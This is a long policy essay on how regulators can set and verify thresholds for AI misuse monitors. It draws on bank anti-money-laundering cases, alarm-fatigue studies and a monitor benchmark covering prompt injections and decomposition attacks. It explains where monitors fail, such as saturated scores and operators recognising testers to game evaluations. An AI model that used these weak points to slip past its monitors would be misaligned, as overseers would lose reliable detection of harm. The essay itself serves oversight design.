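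An American bank's software flags transactions that might be money laundering. The bank chooses the thresholds and pays the investigators who read the alerts. If it has reason to suspect a crime behind a transaction of $5,000 or more, it must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. A missed launderer mostly harms the victims of the underlying crime and may be a profitable customer for the bank, so without fines, the bank would have a clear reason to flag too little.

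### US Bank's alert caps

In February 2018 the parent of US Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, admitted that it had wilfully failed to maintain adequate controls against money laundering from 2009 to 2014. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the company accepted as accurate, explains how the bank set its thresholds.

The bank's software scored each transaction by how unusual it was for that customer, and separately ran 22 rules, called queries, that looked for particular warning signs. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the scoring part to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, whatever their scores. It reviewed up to 1,500 of these alerts a month in 2004 but only 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. It usually justified the cuts by saying that investigators would find more by working on the queries, but it also capped the six queries that raised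 the most alerts. In June 2013, a report on wire transfers listed over 57,000 customers (possibly with some duplicates), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

If investigators can read only 500 alerts, it makes sense to give them the 500 with the highest scores, but the bank was wrong to treat the number of investigators as fixed. As late as 2012, it had over $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in 2009 that suspicious activity reports were on track to be 47% above their 2007 level, while staffing had risen by 15.6%. He sent a similar memo the following April, and the bank hired two more investigators several months later.

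His successor ordered an end to the monthly quota, and in February 2013 the bank replaced it with a fixed score threshold chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The threshold produced between 380 and 610. The bank now used a threshold, as the industry expected, but did not review noticeably more alerts.

### What lay just below the threshold

From at least 2007, US Bank tested several queries by having investigators review a sample of cases just below the cutoff as if the software had flagged them. In 2009, 17 of the 47 cases tested by October led to a suspicious activity report. That is 36%, though an officer's memo gives it as 26%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests said that the share of cases leading to such reports over the past year had ranged from 30% to 80% across the four queries tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average as 50%.

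At a rate of 50%, two more investigations would have produced one more report on average. Stopping there makes sense only if a missing report does less harm than carrying out two more investigations. Some harmful cases fall just below even the best threshold, but finding them in half the sample is strong evidence that the threshold is too high.

The staff who tuned the system wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to do so. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually rise above the threshold anyway, but in the small sample behind this claim the figure was below half. According to the Justice Department, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding reportable activity that it didn't have the staff to deal with.

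An AI operator could run the same test. Suppose the operator in the running example has a threshold of 3.57 and reviews every interaction that scores within 10% below it. That takes about 490 reviews a day and finds 1.3 harmful cases. The random 5% sample takes 50,000 reviews a day and finds one every three days. Testing near the threshold therefore takes far fewer reviews to learn whether to lower it. But it misses harmful interactions with low scores, so it can't replace the random sample for estimating the detection rate.

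### What enforcement changed

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), US Bank's main regulator, repeatedly warned the bank not to base its monitoring on the size of its staff, but the bank hid the caps from the OCC. Its former anti-money-laundering officer described the controls to a colleague as "smoke and mirrors". Fear of the regulator may have helped to end the tests, since he had pointed out in a 2009 memo that a regulator could use the results to demand more reviews. The OCC found evidence of the caps only in 2014, when it assigned a new examiner who had worked at the bank.

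Enforcement had a clearer effect once the regulator knew what to look for. Under a 2015 order, the bank re-examined several six-month periods, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports covering $719 million in transactions. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the reports to suppressed alerts and most of the rest to money transfers that the bank hadn't monitored. By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

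About one new alert in eleven led to a report, so the extra alerts weren't all noise. But a report records only a suspicion, and neither agency says how many of the 2,121 reports involved a crime. The case shows that enforcement made the bank report more suspicious activity, but it is weaker evidence that enforcement caught more launderers.

The parent company agreed to pay $528 million, including $75 million to the OCC, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp For Violations*. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but would treat it as paid once it received $70 million and the company met the Justice Department's terms. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) gives a total of $613 million, including the Federal Reserve's penalty. FinCEN later fined a former executive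 $450,000 over the caps and understaffing.

The bank paid these sums both for the caps and for failing to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday lending business. In April 2011 the software flagged an account connected to him. A branch employee hesitated to question such a valuable customer, and an analyst closed the alert before anyone had explained the transactions. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people at OpenAI likewise decided not to take a monitor's flag further.

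### TD Bank had seen the warning

TD Bank, the tenth largest in the United States, knew about a February 2018 settlement whose details match US Bank's. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* for TD's 2024 guilty plea quotes an executive assuring colleagues that TD tested below its own thresholds and would consider lowering them if it found enough reportable activity. But TD had effectively stopped this testing by the start of 2018, and over the next five years it tested only one of about 40 monitoring rules.

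Gaps in coverage probably mattered more. TD monitored about 8% of its transactions, which left $18.3 trillion unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. It removed at least nine rules and added none between 2014 and late 2022. When staff proposed changes to the rules on high-risk countries, managers approved only those that would not increase false alarms. The rules for Zelle, a payment app, raised an alert only for more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, although customers could move only $10,000 through it in 30 days. These rules could hardly ever raise an alert, but the bank could still tell its regulator that it monitored Zelle.

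Da Ying Sze, who laundered more than $470 million through TD, said its policies were by far the most permissive of the banks he had tried. This supports the earlier concern that attackers move to whichever operator flags least, so pressure on one bank may shift some crime to another.

TD paid $37.5 million in penalties in 2013 and then saw another bank pay far more. Neither penalty led it to fix its monitoring, partly because the people who controlled the settings had other incentives. The two senior compliance executives praised themselves in their annual self-assessments for keeping costs flat. TD's later penalty came years afterward and fell mainly on the company. FinCEN fined TD a record $1.3 billion, and the Justice Department's settlement was worth $1.8 billion, according to *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*.

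### New York's attempt to ban staffing-based thresholds

In December 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services proposed a rule, Part 504, that would have directly banned what US Bank did. The proposal, quoted in Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Proposes New AML Sanctions Programs and Annual Cert* (2015), would have barred a bank from altering its monitoring to avoid filing reports or because it "does not have the resources to review the number of alerts generated".

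The final rule of 2016 dropped this ban. Instead, a bank that identifies a need for material improvement must document the problem and its plan to fix it. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) describes other concessions to the industry, such as applying the detailed monitoring requirements only "to the extent they are applicable". The final rule still requires funding and qualified staff. The board or senior officers must also submit a yearly statement on compliance, as NYDFS's *Redline of Proposed vs Final Rule* shows.

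The dropped ban would have been hard to enforce because it depended on the bank's reason for a change, and US Bank's minutes show how easily staff can write down a different reason. Still, an investigator who obtained the 2009 memo could have used it as evidence of a violation.

A bank that can neither raise its threshold nor hire investigators will also build up a backlog. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), most of which TD neither admits nor denies, says TD had over 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018. The next year, TD's head of anti-money-laundering responded to concerns about resources partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The backlog eventually shrank after TD hired more staff, paid overtime and changed its procedures. A regulator tracking only the backlog's size couldn't have told how much of the drop came from less careful reviews.

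### Crying wolf

A bank that fears fines can also report too many transactions. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2007) models this. A bank spends money to monitor a transaction and learns something about how suspicious it is. The government can't verify what the bank learned and sees only whether it filed a report. It uses the reports to choose what to investigate. If an unreported transaction turns out to be money laundering, the government fines the bank, even if the transaction had looked fairly harmless.

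If the fine is very low, the bank has no reason to monitor or report. As the fine rises, the bank first reports the most suspicious transactions and then increasingly doubtful ones. If the fine is high enough, it reports everything. The government then knows no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing, and the bank no longer has a reason to pay for careful monitoring. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and a fee for each report.

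In the running example, sending more reports to an outside agency can lead it to find fewer harmful cases. Suppose an operator passes every flag to an agency that can open 200 cases a day and doesn't see the scores. At a threshold of 3.57, the agency can open every flagged case, and it finds 2.8 harmful ones a day. If an excessive penalty moves the threshold to 1.50, the monitor flags 9.3 harmful cases a day along with 66,800 harmless ones. The agency then opens 200 at random and finds a harmful case about once every 36 days.

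Starting with the highest scores would avoid this loss, as with the operator's own reviewers. A penalty for misses therefore does less damage when the report includes a suspicion score for each case.

American reporting has grown roughly as the model predicts. Banks filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and about 733,000 in 2008. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial institutions of all kinds filed about 4.6 million. Fear of fines may have driven this growth, but the number of payments also grew, fraud moved online, and the law extended reporting duties to more businesses.

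The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to contact from law enforcement. In the European Union, Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that authorities investigated about 10% of reports further, a share that hadn't changed since 2006.

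Both figures probably understate how useful the reports are. American investigators can search the whole database without telling the bank, and a report nobody follows up this year may connect two suspects later. The tax agency's criminal investigators have said that over 80% of the cases they recommended for prosecution involved a main suspect named in a related filing, though those filings include routine reports of large cash transactions. The reports clearly still contain some useful information, but the figures can't show whether the most recent million added much.

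### What more alarms do to the people who answer them

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

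Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for about 210 hours. No action was required for 87% of the patient alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so a busy shift could have caused both the alarms and the delays. Nurses may also have been right to finish another task first when they knew the patient was stable.

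Experiments can separate these explanations. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students responded to about the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who responds to a quarter of alarms, without being able to tell which are real, misses three-quarters of the real ones. A similar problem occurred with rare targets in the laboratory baggage searches described earlier. Lowering a monitor's threshold makes harmful cases rarer among the flags reviewers read.

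A study of breast-cancer screening comes closer to measuring how extra flags affect final detection. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which introduced software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist. At those seven, the false-positive rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies increased by about 20%. The share of cancers found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

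Lowering the threshold reduces the number of harmful cases caught only if reviewer fatigue is severe. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful cases they read at a threshold of 3.57, confirming about two a day. If a regulator forces the threshold down to 2.27 and the operator hires enough people to read every flag, reviewers will confirm more cases unless they recognise fewer than 26% of the harmful ones they read. A smaller drop in recognition would still raise the cost of each extra catch, which could make the change not worth the money.

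### When pressure helps

Pressure is most likely to improve detection when the capacity to review flags grows with their number. US Bank filed its late reports after it lifted its caps, and it then hired many more investigators. TD responded more slowly to a tougher monitor. According to FinCEN, the bank estimated that the extra alerts from its new system would require almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. Between August 2023 and February 2024, its executives received at least four presentations on the difference in coverage, but the bank began to act only after a regulator found out.

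False alarms also need to cost the operator something. In the running example, if an operator loses $5 million for each miss, a fee of $450 per flag would move its threshold from 1.50 back up to 2.27. The fee would be a bad idea for an operator that already flags too little, and it could tempt any operator to handle true cases without reporting them.

The operator also needs to learn which flags were useful. A bank that rarely hears what became of its reports can't easily learn which ones to stop filing. Testing cases that scored below the threshold shows which ones the operator should have flagged. A regulator that punishes the misses these tests find will discourage testing unless it also requires the tests.

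AI operators have some advantages over banks. A monitor can block a request or pause an agent without waiting for an outside investigator, so the crying-wolf problem arises mainly when the operator refers cases to the police or sends alerts to customers. A second AI model can review flags without getting tired, and an operator can add computing power faster than a bank can train investigators. But the second model may repeat the monitor's mistakes, and people still have to handle the hardest cases.

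Other differences make pressure on AI operators less likely to work. Banks and their regulators share a legal definition of what a bank must report, so investigators could say that 17 of those 47 cases should have led to a report. AI operators usually write their own definition of what to flag, and two reviewers may disagree on whether a monitor should have flagged a conversation about viruses or violence. A false alarm also does more harm when it interrupts someone's work than when it leads a bank to file a confidential report.

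Regulators also had better access to US Bank than an outsider normally has to an AI company. The OCC reviewed the bank's monitoring software in 2008 and 2010, and the bank gave it documents that listed monthly alert targets. Even so, the caps lasted until 2014. An auditor who visits an AI company once a year and reads the documents it provides could miss similar caps for at least as long.

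## What a rule should fix: a score cutoff, an audit rate or a detection rate

US Bank's switch from an alert quota to a score threshold changed little, because the bank still chose the number. To bind an operator, a regulator or a contract has to set a number that the operator would otherwise choose. That could be the flagging threshold (a score cutoff), the number or share of cases that people review (an audit rate), or a minimum detection rate.

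Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. Technology-based rules prescribe what a company does, performance-based rules prescribe the result, and management-based rules make the company plan how it will control a risk. Cutoffs and audit rates prescribe actions, while a detection rate prescribes a result. The Mercatus Center repeats a Federal Aviation Administration saying that the purest performance standard is "Be safe", and says that few real rules prescribe only actions or only results.

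The table applies one rule of each kind to the running example. Under the audit rule, people review the 1,000 highest-scoring interactions each day and are assumed to recognise every harmful one.

| Situation | Cutoff of 2.27 | 1,000 top-score reviews a day | Detection rate of 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 77% caught, 11,600 false alarms | 46% caught | 77% caught, 11,600 false alarms |
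| New version scores everything 0.5 lower | 59% caught, 2,800 false alarms | 46% caught | 77% caught, 11,600 false alarms |
| Traffic and harm both grow tenfold | 77% caught, 116,000 false alarms | 23% caught | 77% caught, 116,000 false alarms |
| Attackers lower the average harmful score from 3 to 2 | 39% caught, 11,600 false alarms | 14% caught | 77% caught, 102,000 false alarms |

### A cutoff keeps its number but not its meaning

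An operator that installs the new version shown in the second row still complies with a cutoff of 2.27, but its monitor now misses four in ten harmful interactions. Its staff may see the update as an improvement because false alarms fall by three-quarters.

An operator could also do this on purpose. If it preferred a threshold of 3.57, it could subtract 1.3 from every score before applying the legal cutoff. It would then comply while catching 28%. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, describe a similar weakness in a ban on using race as an input to AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate through related variables, such as zip codes.

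Scores can also fail by accident. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested language models that read an AI agent's conversations and rate how suspicious they are. One model, Qwen3.6, writes out its reasoning first by default, and with that setting on it used up its word limit before giving a score. The software then recorded the lowest possible score. With this fault, the monitor ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones no more often than chance, compared with about 97% of the time without it. An operator whose monitor had the fault would still comply with a rule that fixed the score cutoff. The fault was easy to spot without knowing which conversations were harmful, because the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10.

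Fixing a calibrated probability instead of a raw score partly solves this problem. If probabilities are calibrated, about one in 10,000 of the interactions assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000 turns out to be harmful. In the example, a raw score of 2.27 corresponds to almost exactly 1 in 10,000, which is also the break-even probability for flagging given earlier. If the new version lowers every raw score by 0.5, recalibration moves the raw threshold to 1.77, and the monitor catches 77% again.

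Calibration has three weaknesses as a legal standard:

- It depends on the base rate. An operator that assumes harm is ten times rarer than it is will use a raw threshold of 3.04 and catch 48%.
- It is expensive to check. Reviewers would have to read 100,000 interactions scored at 1 in 10,000 to find about ten harmful ones.
- A bad monitor can be well calibrated. If a cheaper monitor gave harmful interactions an average score of only 2, an operator that flagged at 1 in 10,000 would catch 44%. A monitor that gave every interaction a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be perfectly calibrated, because that is the base rate, and would never flag anything.

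### False-positive rates that a monitor cannot reach

The running example assumes that scores vary smoothly, so an operator can get any false-positive rate by moving the threshold. But many monitors built on language models give whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, which leaves only a few thresholds to choose from.

Pramod and colleagues found an extreme case when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to detect decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless conversations, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. An operator with a 10% false-positive budget would have to use 10, where the monitor caught 55% of the attacks. With the same design and budget, the other models caught between 88% and 98%, although most were only slightly better at ranking harmful conversations above harmless ones. The sample included only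 about 130 harmless conversations, so the true false-positive rate at 10 could be as high as 2%.

Ties at the top of the scale cause a worse problem. If 15% of harmless conversations get the highest possible score, any threshold low enough to flag anything will flag at least 15% of them. The paper calls this minimum the saturation floor. One monitor had a floor of 63% in a test of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The harmless conversations in that test also contained injections, but the agent had ignored them. The monitor gave many of these conversations the top score because it rated the whole conversation, not the agent's behaviour.

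A regulator could therefore write a rule that some monitors can't meet. In tests with the model Gemma 4, five of the six main combinations of monitor design and attack type had no usable threshold at a false-positive budget of 2%. If a regulator required the 1.16% false-positive rate of the best threshold in the running example, operators in those five cases could comply only by flagging nothing.

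An operator can flag a random portion of the tied cases, but any harmful ones among the rest then get through. Averaging several ratings of the same message produces finer scores, though it doesn't always help. The monitor with the 63% floor, for example, already averaged five ratings.

### An audit rate guarantees effort

A rule that people must review the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations avoids some of these problems. Subtracting 0.5 or 1.3 from every score doesn't change their order, so the reviewers read the same conversations. The operator can also use the rule to work out how many reviewers to hire, the decision that US Bank got wrong.

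A fixed number of daily reviews catches a smaller share of harmful interactions as traffic grows. With one million interactions a day, 1,000 reviews catch 46% of the harmful interactions. With ten million and the same base rate, 1,000 reviews catch about 23%, and the number of missed cases rises from about five a day to 77. Reviewing a fixed 0.1% of interactions would keep detection at 46%, but would require 10,000 reviews a day at the higher volume.

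If a rule fixes the share of monitored traffic that must be reviewed, an operator can do fewer reviews by monitoring less traffic. With a required share of 0.1%, an operator that monitors 60% of its traffic needs only 600 reviews per million interactions and catches about 28% of all harmful interactions. A fixed share also gives the operator no reason to respond when attackers rephrase their requests, because it can keep reviewing 0.1% while detection falls to 14%.

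The easiest way to comply without catching more is to review badly, which TD Bank's managers considered when they looked for ways to make investigations less rigorous. Coglianese and Crum describe a fatal example of inattentive oversight. In 2018, a self-driving car in Arizona detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but couldn't classify her. The person responsible for taking over was allegedly watching television on her phone. A rule can require someone to sit in the car or open 1,000 conversations a day, but it can't easily make that person pay attention.

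### Top-score review and random review

If a rule requires only 1,000 reviews a day, the operator can choose which interactions to review. Picking those with the highest scores finds 4.6 harmful interactions a day, while picking at random finds about one every 100 days.

Random review is still useful, because reviewers who read only the highest-scoring conversations never see the ones the monitor scored low. If attackers discovered a phrasing that always scored 0.5, none of their conversations would reach the top 1,000, however many there were. A random sample could include some of them. Unlike with a top-score review, reviewers can also use it to estimate total misses, like the earlier estimate from 5% of unflagged traffic.

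An operator could set aside 100 of its 1,000 daily reviews for random selection and still catch 45% of harmful interactions, down from 46%. But a random sample that small would contain a harmful interaction only about once every 1,000 days, so it couldn't measure the detection rate for a harm as rare as the one in the example. It would reveal a surge of new attacks, since 10,000 undetected harmful interactions a day would put about one in the sample each day. Measuring the detection rate takes a sample like OpenAI's 5%, which only automated reviewers can read at this scale.

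An operator can reduce the number of reviews by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. At a threshold of 2.27, about 90% of the harmful interactions that the monitor misses score above 1, but only 15% of the unflagged harmless ones do. Reviewing a random 5% of the unflagged interactions that score above 1 takes about 7,400 reviews a day. Reviewing 5% of all unflagged interactions takes 49,400 and finds only slightly more misses. The operator would still need to sample the lower-scoring interactions at a lower rate, in case a new kind of attack scores low.

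### A detection rate depends on the test

A required detection rate is closest to what potential victims want, and the operator can't meet it by relabelling scores. But it is easy to set too high. Requiring 90% detection would force the threshold in the example down to about 1.72, where the monitor raises about 43,000 false alarms a day. The total cost to everyone would be $2.64 million a day, about the same as at a threshold of 3.04, where the detection rate is only 48%.

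A minimum detection rate with no limit on false alarms invites what The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) calls tunnel vision. American regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Adults struggled with them too, and many left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to require that adults be able to open the containers too. A rule on monitors can avoid the same mistake by limiting both missed detections and false alarms, as UL 2034 does.

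Since nobody knows which real interactions are harmful, a rule has to measure the detection rate on a test set. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, notes that performance rules differ in how close the required outcome is to the regulator's real goal. Such rules can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Early air bag tests used crash dummies the size of an average man, and the air bags that passed created additional risks for children and smaller adults.

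An unrepresentative test set could hide a similar problem in a monitor. With a 10% false-positive budget for each type of attack, one of the Qwen3.6 monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested caught 96% of decomposition attacks but only 25% of prompt injections. On a test with 95 decomposition attacks for every five injections, it would catch about 92% of attacks overall, so it would meet a 90% floor while missing three of every four injections. A separate floor for each type of attack would prevent this but would require a larger test set.

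The test also needs a definition of a detection. If an AI refuses a harmful request and the monitor flags the conversation, an operator might want to count the flag as a detection. Pramod and colleagues count it as a false alarm if the AI refuses before doing anything harmful. Suppose the AI would refuse the request in half the test cases, and the monitor flags all of those cases but only 60% of the rest. The operator could report a detection rate of 80%, although the monitor catches 60% of the cases where only the monitor could have stopped the harm.

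Timing also matters, because a flag raised after data has been stolen can't undo the theft. The paper gives a monitor credit only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. One of the best designs flagged 93% of decomposition attacks, but only 50% within that window. Nearly all the other flags came before the first harmful step. A rule meant to protect victims could count an early flag that stops an attack, but it shouldn't count flags that come after the damage.

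### Tuning to the test and novel attacks

An operator can pass a test without catching more real harm, just as carmakers have passed emissions tests without cutting pollution. Coglianese and Nash compare two diesel engine scandals in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. For nearly seven years, Volkswagen programmed its engines to meet American limits in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted more than 40 times as much pollution as the standard allowed. Makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s, and the trucks released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides.

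A dishonest AI operator could inflate its test results by lowering its threshold whenever it recognised a tester's account. An honest operator could also inflate them, to a lesser extent, by retraining its monitor on every test case it failed, until the monitor recognised the style of the test better than it recognised harm. Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concludes that performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured".

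Even an honest result can say little about attacks that weren't in the test. Anthropic's new cyber classifier blocked one known technique in over 99% of attempts. Suppose that technique makes up 20% of attacks and a monitor catches 99% of those but only 40% of the rest. Overall detection is

0.20 × 99% + 0.80 × 40% = 52%.

Attackers will also drop a technique that no longer works. Once it makes up only 5% of attacks, overall detection is about 43%, although the monitor is no worse than before.

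Whoever writes the tests therefore has to keep adding new attacks. An outside laboratory is more neutral than an operator, but it may not know what attackers are currently doing, while operators see real attempts. A sensible rule would require operators to report the attacks they discover their monitors missed, and have an outside body turn the reports from all operators into new test cases. An operator then couldn't tune its monitor only to the attacks in its own history.

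Producing the cases needn't take much computing. Pramod and colleagues used one language model to write about 6,200 conversations, which they estimate took 8 to 11 hours on a single high-end processor. But they started from existing attack data, so somebody still has to collect examples of each new attack. Labelling is also uncertain, since two AI raters marking where the harm began in 40 conversations chose exactly the same message in only about two-thirds of them. The researchers also caution that good results on their benchmark don't establish that a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary.

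### Letting operators set limits and checking the results

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit industries where companies differ widely and regulators struggle to measure results. Both conditions apply to AI monitors. Coglianese and Crum recommend this approach for AI in general. They accept performance tests for narrow uses, such as AI-assisted braking in cars, but expect such tests to be more difficult for models that people can use for almost anything.

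One precedent comes from food safety, where the US Department of Agriculture began in 1996 to require meat and poultry processors to identify each point where they could control a hazard and to set their own limit there. If a processor exceeds a limit, it must find and remove the cause and keep any affected food off the market. Inspectors can read a processor's plan and records and take their own samples. A company that ships contaminated food may be breaking the rules regardless of its plan.

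The state AI laws resemble the planning half of this system, since they make developers write and follow their own frameworks. They have no equivalent of the inspector's meat sample, so an operator could choose a threshold of 3.57, document it and comply in full.

### Combining the obligations

A combined rule might require a detection rate of at least 77%, a false-positive rate of at most 1.2%, a random audit of 5% of unflagged traffic, and a report soon after any change to the monitor. The operator would choose its own cutoff and record it.

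The random audit helps reveal whether a monitor has been tuned to the test. Suppose the monitor catches 77% of test cases but only 40% of real harmful interactions. Over three months, the 5% audit sample would contain about 27 missed cases, compared with about ten if the monitor performed as well on real traffic as on the test. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, provided the reviewers recognise the harm that the monitor missed.

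The duty to report changes to the monitor shortens the time a fault can last. If the version that scores everything 0.5 lower arrived the day after a quarterly test and the operator kept its old cutoff, the monitor would miss about 160 extra harmful interactions before the next test. A report would trigger a new test at once. As in a contract, the duty has to cover more than the threshold, because changing a monitor's instructions can also change how well it works. In the benchmark, the monitor that did little better than chance against prompt injections ranked harmful conversations correctly about 98% of the time once the researchers told it to judge the agent's latest action.

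The rule also needs to specify which limit to relax if attackers make it impossible to meet both, as in the rephrasing example. In that example, keeping the detection rate at 77% costs everyone a total of $6.3 million a day, while keeping the false-positive rate near 1.2% and letting detection fall to 39% costs $3.6 million. With these prices, the regulator should suspend the detection floor while the operator improves its monitor, and set a deadline for reinstating the floor.

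A fixed 5% audit would be a poor requirement for small operators. An operator with 10,000 interactions a day and the same base rate would review about 500 daily and find a missed case roughly once every two years. It would expose many harmless conversations to review and learn almost nothing about its monitor's detection rate. Small operators could more usefully share a test set, or pool their audit results if they use the same monitor.

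For some harms, nobody yet has a test good enough to support a binding detection rate. A regulator could start with the random audit and the duty to report changes for these harms, since neither needs a test set. The misses that operators found would supply the first test cases, and the regulator could add a minimum detection rate once different testers got similar results for the same monitor.

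## How an outsider can check which threshold is running

In the running example, an operator with a 2% share of the cost of misses saves money if it promises to run its monitor at 2.27 and actually runs it at 3.57. An outsider who wants to rule this out needs evidence for four separate claims:

- The agreed monitor is running, and not a cheaper one.
- It uses the agreed threshold.
- It scores all the traffic that the agreement covers.
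- Somebody acts on the flags as the escalation rule requires.

Evidence for one claim may not prove the others. An examiner could have confirmed every threshold in TD Bank's software without learning that the bank monitored only about 8% of its transactions.

### Planted test cases

A tester can expose a gross breach with only 20 planted cases. An honest operator running at a threshold of 2.27 flags about 15 of them, while a dishonest one running at 3.57 flags about 6. If the tester requires at least 11 flags to pass, the honest operator fails about one time in 100, and the dishonest one passes about as rarely.

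Supporting a claim about a particular detection rate takes more cases. If the monitor catches 29 out of 29, the tester can be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 90%, because a monitor at exactly 90% would catch them all with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7%. But a monitor that catches 98% of harmful cases would fail this test about 44% of the time by missing at least one. If the tester allows one miss, the same conclusion requires 46 cases. Telling a rate of 77% from one of 67% takes a few hundred cases, as in the example of a threshold clause.

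A planted case passes through the whole system, so a poor result can reveal a cheaper monitor, a higher threshold or a gap in coverage, but it doesn't show which of these is the cause. For example, a monitor with a threshold of 3.04 that checks all traffic catches 48% of harmful cases, and one with a threshold of 2.27 that checks 60% of traffic catches 46%. Telling those two apart would take more planted cases than is practical. Planted cases also test the escalation rule if the tester records how long the operator takes to block a request or pause an agent.

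### Flag counts on harmless text

A tester can tell which threshold is running by sending the monitor 10,000 harmless requests that resemble the operator's real traffic and counting the flags. At a threshold of 2.27, the monitor flags about 116 of them, and at 3.57 it flags about 2.

| What the operator runs | Flags among 100 harmful cases | Flags among 10,000 harmless samples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 2.27 on all traffic | 77 | 116 |
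| Threshold of 3.04 on all traffic | 48 | 12 |
| Threshold of 3.57 on all traffic | 28 | 2 |
| Threshold of 2.27 on 60% of traffic | 46 | 70 |
| No monitor, with 1.16% of traffic flagged at random | 1 | 116 |

The last row shows why both tests are needed. An operator that flagged conversations at random would produce the right number of flags but catch almost nothing.

Harmless samples are easy to write because nobody has to invent a convincing example of wrongdoing. But the expected number of flags depends on the samples as well as the threshold, since questions about poisons, for example, score higher than questions about cooking. The parties would therefore have to run the agreed monitor on the samples once, record how many it flags, and use that number as the reference.

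An outsider can also track the total number of flags on real traffic without planting anything. If the total fell from about 11,600 a day to 180 while traffic stayed the same, the operator would need to explain why. A smaller fall could come from a better monitor or different customers, so it would justify asking the operator about it but wouldn't prove a breach.

### How an operator could recognise the tester

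Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests of its diesel cars. The software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers, so the readings differed from those of ordinary driving. The software ran the full emission controls only when the readings matched a test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in emissions by taking measurements on the road with portable equipment.

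An AI operator that wanted to lower its threshold only for testers would have plenty of similar clues for identifying them. A tester's account may be new, send 20 harmful requests in one afternoon and never follow up on an answer.

An outsider can check whether known testers get a different threshold from ordinary customers by sending matching cases through two sets of accounts. The operator knows that one set belongs to the tester. The other set looks like ordinary customers, with cases spread over several weeks and mixed with harmless requests. If the monitor flags 15 of 20 cases from the known accounts and 6 of 20 from the disguised ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

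Many flags are silent, so the tester has to ask the operator which cases it flagged, and the operator could lie. Most of this problem goes away if the operator hands over a sealed list of everything it flagged that month before the tester reveals which cases were planted. The operator then can't add the planted cases it missed.

Hiding the test prompts addresses a different risk, that the operator will tune its monitor to them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on a confidential testing arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also notes that MLCommons built AILuminate, a privately administered benchmark, with reserve prompts so that it could rotate them. But if the test runs on a separate copy of the system, neither arrangement reveals which threshold the operator uses for its customers.

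### Logs and signed records

Logs can show how the monitor treated each real interaction. For each one, the operator would record the time, the monitor's version, the score, the threshold and what happened to any flag.

To stop the operator from rewriting these records later without being noticed, each record can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the record's contents, and changing even one digit of the record produces a different string. Every hour, the operator signs the latest fingerprint and sends it to an outsider. If the operator later alters an earlier record, the fingerprints no longer match the ones it sent. The operator can also keep its threshold secret by sending a fingerprint of the threshold combined with a long random number, and revealing the threshold and the number only to the auditor.

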